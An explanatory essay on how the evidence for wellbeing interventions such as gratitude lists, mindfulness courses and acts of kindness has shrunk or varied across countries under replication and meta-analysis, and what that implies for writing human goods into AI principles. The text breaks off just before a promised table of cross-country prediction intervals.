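# What the replication and cross-cultural record of wellbeing interventions implies for writing human goods into AI

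## Wellbeing interventions, their evidence, and why AI designers might rely on it

A wellbeing intervention is a structured exercise or programme for raising wellbeing, such as a gratitude list or a mindfulness course. Psychologists began to develop and test many of these after 2000. Schools, employers, health services and the press took them up, often presenting them as good for anyone. Some benefits have held up well, but larger and more careful studies have since found smaller benefits, differences between countries and, for some people, signs of harm.

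This history matters for AI because developers now write down what their systems should promote in people's lives. A developer may want a chatbot to be good for its users without imposing one religion's or one country's idea of a good life. Psychology is an obvious place to look because it seems to offer interventions that work for people in general.

### What participants do

The gratitude list is the simplest of these exercises. In *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked one group of American adults to list five things from the previous week for which they felt grateful. The median participant in their experiments spent under three minutes on a gratitude task. In *Positive Psychology and Gratitude Interventions*, Cunha, Pellanda and Reppold (2019) tested a longer version in Brazil, where participants set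 aside ten to twenty minutes before bed each night for two weeks to list five things from that day.

The writer of a gratitude letter picks one person who has been especially generous and describes what that person did and how it affected the writer's life. In the version Dang and colleagues used, the writer doesn't show the letter to anyone. Vannoy, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Affective Experience of Writing a Gratitude Letter*, trace the exercise to a 2005 study in which participants also delivered the letter in a "gratitude visit".

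A mindfulness course is a much bigger undertaking. Participants learn, mostly through meditation, to pay attention to present experience on purpose and without judging it. Jon Kabat-Zinn created the original eight-week programme at a Massachusetts hospital, where people have taken it since 1979. UMass Memorial Health's *Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction (MBSR)* now lists eight weekly classes of two and a half hours, one all-day class, and 45 to 60 minutes of daily home practice, which add up to well over sixty hours.

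In an act-of-kindness exercise, people do kind acts on a schedule. Lyubomirsky, Sheldon and Schkade (2005) describe an experiment in which students performed five kind acts a week for six weeks, such as donating blood or visiting an elderly relative. Wellbeing rose only among the students who did all five acts in a single day. *Practice Random Acts of Kindness* (2022), a handout for the public, tells readers to do five kind acts on one day this week and write each one down, and cites the 2005 article as evidence. Lyubomirsky and colleagues called the evidence preliminary. They had not tested whether the gains lasted, and they wrote that "Any one particular activity will not help every person become happier."

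### How positive psychology came to promote them

The research programme behind these exercises can be dated fairly exactly to January 2000, when Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi's *Positive Psychology* introduced a special issue of *American Psychologist*. Before the Second World War, they argued, psychology had three missions: to cure mental illness, to make everyone's life more fulfilling, and to nurture talent. After the war, on their account, money from two US government bodies, the Veterans Administration and the National Institute of Mental Health, changed the field. Psychologists could now earn a living by treating mental illness and win grants by studying it, and the other two missions were neglected.

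The proposed remedy was positive psychology, a science of positive experience, character traits and institutions. Its founders wrote that the social sciences could "show what actions lead to well-being", and they expected the coming century to produce a science of what lets individuals, communities and societies flourish. They made these claims before most of the evidence existed, and they admitted that psychologists so far had "scant knowledge of what makes life worth living".

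Three private foundations and the National Institute of Mental Health were among the funders of *Positive Psychology Progress* (2005), an article on the field's first five years. The John Templeton Foundation was the main funder of gratitude research. *The Science of Gratitude*, a survey the Greater Good Science Center wrote for that foundation, counts three peer-reviewed papers with gratitude as a major subject in 2000, 21 in 2008 and 111 in 2015. The survey also presents gratitude as an inherent part of human nature, with roots in evolution, brain anatomy and child development, though it acknowledges that culture shapes it heavily. Even if people in every society feel gratitude, writing a list of blessings may not make them happier in every society.

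The exercises soon became common advice. According to What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* (2023), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found that the five most common suggestions in media stories on how to be happier were expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, practising mindfulness or meditation, and spending time in nature. Promoters made the broadest claims for mindfulness. *Mindfulness-based programmes for mental health promotion in adults in nonclinical settings* (Galante, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) notes that they often present it as a "universal tool" against stress, open to anyone anywhere.

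### How researchers measure a benefit

The benefit is usually subjective wellbeing, or how people rate their own lives and feelings. Its three parts are positive affect (pleasant moods and emotions), negative affect (unpleasant moods and emotions) and life satisfaction (a person's judgement of their life as a whole). Dang and colleagues measured positive affect by asking people how well words such as "happy" and "content" described them at that moment, negative affect with words such as "sad" and "anxious", and life satisfaction with five statements, including one about whether their life is close to their ideal. The parts can change by different amounts. Coles, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*, tested six short gratitude exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries and found that the average effect on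 positive affect was about three times as large as the effect on life satisfaction.

To find out whether an exercise causes a benefit, researchers run a randomised trial. They assign people by chance either to the exercise or to a control group, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The result is an effect size, written d or g (g includes a small correction for small samples):

d = (average score of the treated group − average score of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

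The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Choi, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures*, pooled 145 papers from 28 countries and found an average effect of g = 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average treated person at about the 57th percentile of the control group, rather than the 50th. A randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 55 times in 100. On the seven-point life-satisfaction scale of Dang and colleagues, 0.19 would be about a third of a point. That may still be worthwhile for an exercise that takes three minutes and costs nothing.

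An average effect of 0.19 could mean that everyone gains a little, or that some people gain a good deal while others lose. Vannoy and colleagues sorted 487 people who wrote gratitude letters into three groups by how their feelings changed. One group had less positive and more negative feeling than before. This is only suggestive evidence of harm, because sorting people by change will turn up a group that got worse in almost any sample. This group had also started out in relatively good spirits, which tend to slip back anyway.

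The measured benefit of a gratitude exercise depends heavily on what the control group does. A passive control group does nothing or waits its turn, while an active one does a different task, so that both groups get the attention and the sense of taking part. In Cunha and colleagues' two-week trial, one active control group listed daily hassles and another listed any five events that had affected them. Just after the two weeks, the gratitude group's advantage in positive affect was d = 0.60 over the hassles group and 0.38 over the events group. Its life satisfaction was higher than the hassles group's but not significantly different from that of the events group, whose members had often written down pleasant things. More than two-thirds of those enrolled had dropped out by then, so none of these figures is firm. Dang and colleagues found that listing hassles lowered positive affect below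 the level of participants who had done no task, so a trial that compares gratitude with hassles partly measures the harm done by listing hassles. According to *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention’s Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, the first review of gratitude exercises covered 12 studies and found a benefit over hassles lists but none over other controls.

Preregistration means publicly fixing the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Without it, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways and publish whichever way worked, which helped inflate the early estimates. In Scientific American, Dunn compared this to shooting arrows first and drawing the target afterwards. When Folk and Dunn applied current standards of sample size and preregistration to the five popular strategies, only 57 of more than 500 studies qualified. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist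 at Oxford, was less concerned. He told the Science Media Centre that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good", that lacking it doesn't make a good study bad, and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. Bird is right about single studies, but combining studies cannot recover results that nobody published.

Two further terms describe how an effect varies from place to place. The between-country spread, written τ (tau), is the standard deviation of the true effect across countries, excluding chance error in each country's result. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, randomly chosen country should fall, usually with 95% probability. It is wider than the confidence interval, which gives the plausible range for the average effect alone. More data will keep narrowing the confidence interval, but if countries really differ,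 the prediction interval stays wide however many people take part.

A rough prediction interval is the average effect plus or minus 1.96 × τ, where τ is the spread of effects across countries. Coles and colleagues put τ between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the outcome. Their average effect on life satisfaction was 0.12, so even the smallest τ gives a range from −0.08 to 0.32, which includes no effect and slight harm. Their average effect on positive affect was 0.37, so even the largest τ gives a range from about zero to 0.74. Uncertainty about the averages would widen both ranges a little. Coles and colleagues conclude that gratitude exercises in a randomly selected country can be expected to improve positive affect, but none of the other outcomes they measured. The average benefits on those other outcomes are real, but they can't be counted on in a country one knows nothing about.

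The same gap appears between trial settings. Galante and colleagues found that mindfulness courses improved wellbeing by an average of 0.33 compared with no intervention, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.54 and a prediction interval of −0.29 to 0.94.

### What "failure" can mean

People say that a psychological finding "failed" when any of three quite different things has happened.

An effect may disappear when others repeat the study. Psychology textbooks once taught that posing the face in an expression, such as a smile, brings on the matching emotion. Then, as Dang and colleagues recall, 17 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the founding experiments, and researchers have since been working out how much confidence the method deserves. Random acts of kindness may be another example, since preregistered experiments have given them little support so far, though that doesn't prove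 they have no effect.

An effect may shrink and survive. Gratitude exercises are the plainest case: the pooled benefit is small, but it has not gone away.

An effect may also hold only in some places. Vannoy and colleagues cite a study in which Americans and South Koreans gained about equally from acts of kindness, but Americans gained more than South Koreans from gratitude exercises. Expressing gratitude may have left the South Koreans feeling more guilt and indebtedness. Repeating the study only in the United States would not have revealed this difference.

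The record of wellbeing interventions includes effects that have vanished, effects that have shrunk and effects that hold only locally, as well as successes. Folk and Dunn found stronger support for being more sociable, and for governments and organisations giving money to people who are badly off. Advisers should drop advice whose effect has vanished. If the effect has only shrunk, they can keep the advice but claim less for it, and if it holds only locally, they need to know who is asking.

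### From a finding to a line in an AI's principles

Value specification means stating what an AI system should promote or respect. Developers can do this with an objective (a quantity the system is trained to increase), a benchmark (a standard test that scores the system's behaviour), or written principles. Some publish their principles as a constitution, a statement of how their AI model should behave and why.

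Suppose a constitution contained the guideline "encourage users to practise gratitude". A designer could easily defend it. Cicero called gratitude the mother of the other virtues, and Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism all commend it. The exercise is quick and free. The published results are also encouraging, perhaps more than they should be. *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions*, a 2026 review, reports a pooled effect of about 0.31 to 0.38 for gratitude exercises, well above the 0.19 of Choi and colleagues. An effect of that size would put the average treated person between the 62nd and 65th percentile of the control group.

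The guideline nevertheless goes far beyond what the trials support. It doesn't distinguish between countries or specify an outcome, though the effect on mood is much larger than the effect on life satisfaction. It also doesn't say how often people should do the exercise. In the 2005 article by Lyubomirsky and colleagues, students who counted their blessings once a week benefited and those who did so three times a week did not, but a chatbot might bring the subject up every evening. The people in the trials had also signed up for a study, whereas a chatbot's user may have come for help with a tax form or a divorce.

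A further problem is that the designer presumably wants users' lives to go well, but the available measure is more likely to be a rating of mood a few minutes later. Such a rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the good the designer wants.

A designer's confidence in this guideline should depend on the evidence for four claims: that gratitude is good for people, that an exercise can produce it, that the exercise raises wellbeing by a worthwhile amount, and that it will do so for this user in this country. That evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another.

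## Why the first estimates of happiness exercises were too high

In 2009 the published evidence suggested that happiness exercises raise wellbeing by about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten years later, researchers reanalyzed the same studies and estimated an effect closer to 0.2. A gap like this can arise without cheating, because small trials often overestimate or underestimate an effect by chance, and the overestimates are easier to publish.

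### The early results

*Positive Psychology Progress* (Seligman, Steen and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known of the early trials. The researchers recruited 577 adults in about a month through a link called "Happiness Exercises" on the website for Seligman's book *Authentic Happiness*, and randomly assigned them to one of six week-long tasks. The placebo group wrote about early memories every night. A second group wrote a letter of gratitude and delivered it in person, and a third wrote down three things that had gone well each day and why. Two more groups took a questionnaire about their strengths of character, such as curiosity or kindness. One was then asked to use a top strength in a new way every day, and the other only to use its top strengths more often. The last group wrote about a time they were at their best and reread the story daily.

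All six groups, including the placebo group, tended to be happier at the end of the week, but the placebo group was back to its starting level a week later. The gratitude visit produced the largest gain, but this had disappeared by three months. People who wrote down three good things, or who used a strength in a new way, were still happier and less depressed after six months than at the start. The other two exercises, much like the placebo, raised happiness only briefly. Seligman and colleagues described the effects as "moderate" or larger and wrote that they had found exercises that "make people lastingly happier".

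This trial was careful for its time, with a placebo group and a six-month follow-up. Its effect sizes are easy to misread, however, because they compare each group with its own score at the start, not with the placebo group. People who look for happiness exercises are often at a low point. These participants were mildly depressed on average, and some would have felt better within a few months whatever they did. In *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions*, White, Uttl and Holder (2019) later calculated how far each exercise group differed from the placebo group in depressive symptoms. Their figures correspond to a d of about 0.06 to 0.32, but they could not give a figure for happiness.

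The analysis also covered only the 411 people who completed all five follow-ups. They had resembled the dropouts at the start, and no exercise lost noticeably more people than another, but the average still left out anyone who quit because an exercise wasn't helping them. The lasting gains were largest among people who kept doing their exercise after the week ended. Participants chose for themselves whether to continue, so the extra practice may have caused the larger gains, or people may have continued because the exercise was already helping them.

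The researchers measured happiness with a new scale they had designed to detect increases. The sample question they published has one answer for boredom, one for neither boredom nor interest, and three for rising degrees of interest. Scores agreed well with older happiness scales, so the new scale is probably a smaller worry than the missing dropouts.

In 2009 Sin and Lyubomirsky published the first meta-analysis of such exercises, pooling results from many studies. It covered 51 interventions, from gratitude lists to courses of therapy. The average effect on wellbeing was d = 0.61 across 49 studies, and the average effect on depression was d = 0.65 across 25. An effect of 0.61 would put the average treated person at about the 73rd percentile of the control group. Other authors cited the meta-analysis nearly 2,000 times over the next ten years.

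### Repeating the trial with a better control task

In *Do Positive Psychology Exercises Work?*, Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews (2012) repeated the 2005 trial with the two exercises whose effects had lasted longest, three good things and using strengths in a new way. They improved the control task to show how much people gain merely from expecting to get better. They also added a "positive placebo", in which people recalled positive early memories. Like the exercise groups, this group thought about pleasant things related to themselves, but without the specific steps that were supposed to make the exercises work.

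Both exercises led to lasting increases in happiness, but so did the positive placebo, which was recalling happy memories. On depression, the exercises did no better than the control task. Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews suggest that any task that brings positive information about oneself to mind may have the same effect. Even if recalling happy memories is simply another good exercise, that would not explain why the happiness gap between the exercises and the ordinary control task was also very small. From the published scores, White and colleagues calculated differences equivalent to a d of about 0.04 for three good things and 0.12 for using strengths.

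If Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews are right, listing three good things might help, but no more than remembering a happy childhood holiday. A designer who wrote "encourage gratitude" into an AI system's principles would then have misidentified the source of any benefit.

Other replications have had similar results. FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists two replications of *Positive Psychology Progress* in its atlas. It counts the 2012 trial as mixed and a 2020 trial in Saudi Arabia as a failure. Participants in the Saudi trial reported being happier and less depressed whichever task they had done. *A replication and conceptual evaluation of commonly used positive psychology interventions* (Woodworth, 2023) also replicated the 2005 trial, and people again improved in every group, including the one given the neutral task.

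When every group improves, the cause could be that people expected to improve, that they received attention, or that a bad period ended on its own. A trial can separate the last cause from the other two only if it includes a group that is given nothing to do.

### How a small effect comes to look large

Suppose that an exercise really does raise wellbeing by d = 0.2, and that a team tests it on 60 people, 30 in each group. Luck in who lands in which group will push the result up or down. The standard error measures the typical size of that push:

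standard error ≈ √(2 ÷ people per group) = √(2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.26

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. To qualify, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 0.51. The true effect is only 0.2, so a team that measured it exactly would not get a significant result.

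About 12 in 100 teams will be lucky enough to get a result above 0.51. This share is the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Those 12 teams will all report a benefit at least two and a half times the true one, and their average result will be about 0.63.

The bias arises because journals have long preferred significant results. If 100 teams ran this trial, journals might publish all 12 of the significant results but only one in five of the other 88, because editors reject the rest or the teams never write them up. A reader who averaged the 30 or so published trials would get about 0.34, which is 70% too high even if every team reported its own result honestly.

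Larger samples remove most of the problem. The table keeps the true effect at 0.2 and changes only the number of people.

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant result | Power | Average significant positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 12% | 0.63 |
| 70 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 22% | 0.43 |
| 390 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 80% | 0.23 |

Psychologists usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which for an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group. Seligman and colleagues analysed groups of 59 to 80. The 2012 replication had groups of 74 to 102, which gave it only about one chance in four of detecting an effect of that size. Its failure to find an advantage over the control task is good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one.

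Across the studies that Sin and Lyubomirsky pooled, smaller ones tended to report larger effects. For a forgiveness programme with 12 participants, White and colleagues list a result equivalent to a d of about 2, which is very large. In a trial of about 300 people, the effect was about 0.16 for a gratitude exercise and about 0.06 for an optimism exercise. In two early gratitude studies by Emmons and McCullough, the effect on positive affect was about 0.2 with 132 people and 0.56 with 65. Those two studies differed in more than size, so the pair proves little on its own.

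Flexible analysis makes the problem worse, because a team that analyses its data in several ways has more chances of finding an effect by luck. If an exercise does nothing and a team tests five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single outcome. Wellbeing outcomes are related, which lowers that figure somewhat, but teams can also choose which follow-up to stress, which participants to leave out and when to stop recruiting. White and colleagues list ten wellbeing scales from a single trial of a talking therapy with 16 patients. The correlations between treatment and outcome ran from 0.63 in favour of the therapy to 0.33 against it. Without preregistration, a team could choose among such scales afterwards and report a result for or against the therapy.

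Weak control tasks also inflate effects, by producing a real difference between the groups that the happiness exercise did little to cause. The gratitude trials that used lists of daily hassles as a comparison had this problem, and so does research on physical exercise. In five large experiments, people felt happier after a single session of physical exercise, but only compared with dull activities such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary about bookbinding. Preregistration doesn't fix this problem, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate of the misleading difference more precise.

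### Averaging the same studies again

White and colleagues reanalysed Sin and Lyubomirsky's 2009 meta-analysis to see how much of its result these problems could explain. The original estimate was a simple average, so the forgiveness programme with 12 people counted as much as a trial with hundreds. When White and colleagues gave larger studies more weight, the estimated effect on wellbeing fell from 0.61 to about 0.49.

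White and colleagues then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They used a limit meta-analysis, which uses the way results change as studies become more precise to estimate what a study of unlimited size would find. This reduced the effect to 0.16, which puts the average participant at about the 56th percentile of the control group. When they recalculated the effects from the original articles, the corrected figure was 0.20. The corrected effect on depression was close to zero in both analyses.

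Sin and Lyubomirsky had noticed the lopsided pattern themselves. They relied on the fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished studies with no effect that it would take to make the pooled result non-significant. That number was reassuringly large, but it bears only on whether there is any effect, and a pooled result can pass the check easily while being three times too big.

The correction treats the link between a trial's size and its result as a bias, but some small trials might report larger effects because the treatment was better. Several of the smallest studies in the 2009 set tested therapy on patients, which is far more intensive than a week of list-making. *Positive psychology interventions* (Bolier, Haverman and colleagues, 2013) pooled 39 randomised studies with 6,139 participants and found larger effects on depression in longer programmes and in those that recruited people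 through a hospital or a referral. So 0.16 may be too low for a course of therapy. For a brief exercise that people do alone, which is what a chatbot would most likely suggest, the large trials point to small effects even without the correction.

Bolier and colleagues' estimate of 0.34 for subjective wellbeing held up fairly well. White and colleagues corrected it to 0.26 and found no clear sign that small studies were distorting it. Bolier and colleagues also found that some of the benefit remained three to six months later. Critics complained that the review's selection of studies was too narrow, since it left out everything before 1998 and all work on meditation. Still, two very different collections of studies give a benefit of roughly 0.2, though White and colleagues' confidence intervals were wide and one just included zero.

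### What Folk and Dunn found when they raised the standard

Corrections of this kind are meant to adjust for bias in the published studies. Folk and Dunn, the psychologists whose reviews the previous section mentioned, instead set aside most of those studies and looked at what the better experiments had found.

The first review, in 2023, began when a journalist asked Dunn how rigorous the research behind popular happiness advice was, and she realised she didn't know. She told Science News (*Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, 2023) that she and Folk found the five popular strategies by searching the web for phrases like "how to be happy". They then looked for every experiment that had tested how one of these strategies affected any part of subjective wellbeing, and kept the 57 that passed their checks on sample size and preregistration.

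Some of the 57 studies must have been only large or only preregistered, although What Works Centre for Wellbeing describes them all as both. Its description doesn't fit the counts for individual strategies. LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?* lists 12 large experiments on exercise, for instance, and none was preregistered. Very few studies met both standards. For meditation, exercise and time in nature, about 95% of the studies had too few participants.

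For the second review, in 2024, Folk and Dunn searched for preregistered experiments on any way of increasing happiness, not just popular advice, and found 48 papers. According to Scientific American's *Here’s the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny*, Dunn said most of these papers also had other marks of quality, such as sound methods and large, varied samples. The table gives both reviews' verdicts on the five popular strategies.

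| Strategy | 2023 review: large or preregistered experiments | 2024 review: preregistered experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Short-term gains in mood, with support from several cultures | Supported, though nobody knows how long the gains last |
| Being sociable | Talking to strangers lifts mood (two experiments met both standards); acting extroverted may help | Supported by three experiments |
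| Mindfulness and meditation | One preregistered experiment, which found no benefit; eight large ones, of which six favoured mindfulness courses | No clear benefit, from only two experiments |
| Exercise | Twelve large experiments; people feel better after one session, but no evidence of lasting gains | No experiments found |
| Time in nature | Four large experiments in favour, none preregistered | No experiments found |

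People take mindfulness courses in groups, so some of the benefit in the six favourable results may have come from being with other people.

The evidence was strongest for gratitude and sociability. In one preregistered experiment, more than 900 students either expressed gratitude, by letter, text message or social media, or listed what they had done that day. The gratitude group was happier and more satisfied with life the next day. In another, researchers asked 71 adults to be bold and talkative for a week and 76 others to be quiet and modest. The talkative group reported better moods, although natural introverts gained less.

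The 2024 review also found support for spending money on other people, giving people cash and letting employees nap. It found no clear support for volunteering or random acts of kindness. In one four-week experiment, the wellbeing of people who did kind acts for others changed no more than that of people who were kind to themselves or listed their activities.

The idea that smiling improves mood has held up better. The original experiment, in which people held a pen between their teeth, failed to replicate, so teams from 19 countries tested the idea again with nearly 4,000 people. Holding a pen still didn't improve mood, but people who copied a natural smile reported better moods. A method can fail to replicate even when the idea behind it is sound.

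Even the strategies that passed have modest effects. Dunn told Scientific American that if these were diets, people might lose about four pounds.

### Is preregistration too strict a test?

Several researchers besides Geoffrey Bird defended the older studies. Peter Malinowski, a health psychologist, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people* that standards will always change, so if researchers discard every study that falls short of the latest standards, they will never have much evidence. He thought meta-analyses could partly make up for small samples and missing preregistration.

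Puterman, Zieff and Stoner (2024), in *Strength of evidence for five happiness strategies*, called the conclusions of the 2023 review "premature and misleading". They objected to its definition of happiness, search terms and inclusion criteria, and noted that Folk and Dunn had not registered their own review. The last criticism is fair, because a reviewer who already knows the literature can choose criteria that lead to a preferred answer, just as an experimenter can.

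The power figures support Bird's point that preregistration alone doesn't make a study good. A preregistered trial with 30 people per group still has 12% power to detect an effect of 0.2. We would learn far more from an unregistered trial with thousands of participants and a good control task. NZ Herald's *The science of happiness* makes the related point that a "preregistered" label can make a study look more rigorous than it is.

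Bird's other point, that researchers can combine small studies, is weaker. White and colleagues' work is close to a direct test of it. Ordinary pooling of the 2009 studies gave an estimate of about 0.49, and pooling with a correction gave 0.16. Even a reader who trusts meta-analysis has to choose between these estimates, and the choice depends on an assumption about why small studies report larger effects. Large preregistered trials mostly avoid this problem. Their plans are on record, so other researchers can at least see when a result is missing.

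The strict test provides very little evidence about some strategies. Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation, complained to Scientific American that Folk and Dunn had left out hundreds of studies, and said it was "very obvious" that meditation training reduces anxiety and depression. Folk and Dunn had looked only at people without diagnosed mental health problems, so he may be right about patients even if they are right about everyone else. When Folk and Dunn searched, nobody had published a preregistered test of exercise or time in nature. Someone choosing what an AI system should recommend ought to distinguish strategies that lack good experiments, such as exercise, from strategies that have been tested well and shown no benefit, which is closer to the case for random acts of kindness.

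Dunn says that people who enjoy a morning run or a walk in the woods should carry on. She worries about what happens when advisers overstate the evidence. A parent with two jobs may have only 20 spare minutes in a day, and using them on something useless is a loss. People may also blame themselves. Someone who has heard that meditation makes everybody happier, but feels no different after trying it, may decide that nothing will ever help.

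## How gratitude exercises work, and how their effects differ between countries

Gratitude did better in Folk and Dunn's reviews than most happiness advice. Researchers have given the same gratitude exercises to people in dozens of countries, so gratitude is a good test of whether something that works on average works for people in general. The exercises improve mood a little, at least for a few minutes. But the improvement is much larger in some countries than in others, and nobody can yet predict which countries will see the larger improvements.

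### From remembering a favour to feeling better

According to Cunha and colleagues, gratitude starts when a person recognises that something good has happened and that someone or something else, such as a friend, nature or God, was responsible. People feel most grateful when somebody deliberately makes a sacrifice to help them with something they really value. A gratitude exercise gets people to think about benefits they might otherwise forget or take for granted.

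People who remember a favour often feel warmth, and sometimes also feel indebted. Either feeling can prompt them to return the kindness. Vannoy and colleagues describe a cycle in which the wish to return a kindness strengthens relationships, and stronger relationships bring more pleasant feelings. Suppose a woman remembers that her neighbour once drove her to hospital at night. She may feel warmly towards him, offer to look after his children one weekend, and become closer to him.

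Researchers have tested the first half of this account much better than the second. Dang and colleagues compared seven gratitude exercises and four control tasks in a preregistered experiment with 1,579 Americans. The more gratitude a task produced, the better people felt afterwards. Average gratitude accounted for about 90% of the variation between tasks in positive affect and 85% in negative affect, but only 16% in life satisfaction.

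The figures for mood are very high, but they come from comparing only 11 averages. People also rated how "thankful" and how "happy" they felt on the same list of adjectives, so anything that put them in a good mood could have raised both ratings. Cunha and colleagues still call the mechanism uncertain.

Sending a thank-you text was the only exercise that consistently made people feel more connected to others, and the only one in which they contacted anybody. The typical participant finished the whole study in about 15 minutes, which is too soon to tell whether any friendship had grown closer.

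The exercises may also miss some of what people mean by gratitude. Del Rosario-Gilabert, Regalado-Reyes and Vila-Brunet (2026), in *What is gratitude research missing?*, point out that theories of gratitude have broadened to include its existential, contemplative and ecological sides. Most exercises still ask people to think about a benefit and who provided it. An exercise could fail in some country because it doesn't bring out the kind of gratitude people there feel.

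### Twenty years of shrinking estimates

Robert Emmons and Michael McCullough began this line of research in 2003 by comparing gratitude lists with other tasks, such as listing hassles. Dang and colleagues later measured how much the choice of comparison affects the results. The table shows the effects they found for the most successful gratitude exercises.

| Comparison group | Gain in positive affect (g) | Fall in negative affect (g) |
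|---|---|---|
| Listed hassles | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Did no task | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Listed events or interesting events | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

The effect of gratitude exercises on positive affect appears about twice as large when the control group lists hassles as when it lists events. Dang and colleagues recommend against using hassles lists as a control, except in studies of how to make people feel worse.

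In 2016, Davis and colleagues pooled 32 samples from trials of gratitude exercises. According to *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, they found that the exercises raised psychological wellbeing more than doing no task, but did not raise gratitude itself. This doesn't fit well with the standard account, in which people feel better because they feel grateful. Participants might instead have felt better because they expected to, or because they had been thinking about something pleasant. However, Dang and colleagues found clear rises in gratitude straight after the exercises, so researchers in the older trials may have measured gratitude too late, or measured how grateful people generally are rather than how grateful they felt at that moment. A separate review of six studies of young people found that the exercises were mostly ineffective.

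In 2025, Choi and colleagues published a much larger, preregistered meta-analysis of 727 effect sizes from 24,804 people. The average effect was 0.19 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), and it seemed robust to the publication bias that had inflated earlier estimates. Effects were also larger in randomised trials than in non-randomised studies, the opposite of what we would expect if poor methods were creating the benefit. There is therefore good reason to believe that gratitude exercises have a small average effect.

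Choi and colleagues also found significant differences between the 28 countries, but no characteristic they tested could explain them. Trials in different countries also differ in many other ways, including their methods. If one country's researchers mostly compared gratitude with hassles and another's mostly compared it with ordinary events, the first country would appear to benefit more, even if people in both responded in exactly the same way. To separate the effect of the country from the effect of the method, researchers need to run the same experiment in every country.

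### The same exercises in 34 countries

Coles and colleagues did this with 10,696 people. McCullough, a founder of gratitude research, co-wrote both this study and the 2025 meta-analysis, and so has helped to lower the field's estimates. The team deliberately chose countries that differed culturally in many ways. Paulo Sérgio Boggio, a psychologist who also co-wrote the study, said in an interview for *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions* (Jones, 2026) that about half of all gratitude studies come from the United States.

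Participants used an online tool and did one of nine tasks. The six gratitude exercises were:

- writing a message of thanks to someone and sending it
- writing a letter of thanks without sending it
- listing five things to be grateful for
- listing five good things from the previous day and imagining life without them
- writing a letter of thanks to God, a higher power or a spiritual being
- Naikan, a Japanese practice of reflection, in which people think about what they have received, what they have given and what more they could do

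One control group only answered the questionnaire. The other two wrote about a past event or about interesting recent events. No control group listed hassles, so the comparison was fairer than in many earlier trials.

Compared with the control tasks, the gratitude exercises raised positive affect by d = 0.37, optimism by 0.24, life satisfaction by 0.12 and indebtedness by 0.15. They lowered negative affect by 0.22 and envy by 0.16. The average person who did a gratitude exercise would be at about the 64th percentile of the control group for positive affect and the 55th for life satisfaction.

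Sending a message had the largest effect. Listing five things had the smallest, although it is the most popular of the six exercises and one of the easiest to put in an app. Boggio thinks the social contact made the difference, and told Jones that an effective exercise "must be more than just thinking about something good". Dang and colleagues' results fit this only partly, because unsent letters improved mood about as much as texts did.

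The choice of exercise mattered less than the country. The standard deviation of the true effect was at most 0.08 across exercises and between 0.10 and 0.19 across countries, depending on the outcome. Europa Press' *Cómo practicar la gratitud* (2026) reports that the exercises had their largest impact in Mexico and almost none in Norway, with Brazil in between. Boggio also named Japan as a country where they had little effect.

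The results for single countries are much less certain than the overall average. There were about 315 participants per country. If they were split evenly between the nine tasks, a typical country had about 210 people doing gratitude exercises and 105 doing control tasks. The standard error for that country's effect would be:

√(1 ÷ 210 + 1 ÷ 105) ≈ 0.12

The margin of error would then be about ±0.23, so a country with a true effect of 0.2 could easily show no effect. The highest and lowest of the 34 results are also probably partly due to chance, so Norway's true effect is probably a little higher than measured and Mexico's a little lower. The between-country spread is better evidence that countries really differ, because it excludes this chance error.

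All of these figures come from ratings that participants gave just after the exercise, so they don't show how people felt the next day. Dang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, thought it unlikely that the effects in their American experiments lasted "more than a few minutes". They found no clear change in the emotions that people said they generally felt. People who practise for weeks might gain more, but a single session is poor evidence of that.

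### What to expect in the next country

Someone who wants to recommend gratitude exercises in a country outside the study needs the prediction interval as well as the average effect. The interval is roughly d ± 1.96 × τ, where d is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across countries. If the true effects follow a bell curve, we can also estimate the share of countries where the effect is below zero. For life satisfaction, d is 0.12. If τ is 0.10, zero is 0.12 ÷ 0.10 = 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and about 12% of countries would have a negative effect, or about four out of 34. If τ is 0.19, zero is only 0.63 standard deviations below the average, and the share rises to about 26%, or about nine out of 34.

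Coles and colleagues give τ as a single range covering all six outcomes, so the table shows results for both ends of that range for each outcome. Positive numbers mean a change in the direction the researchers predicted, so a positive number for envy means less envy.

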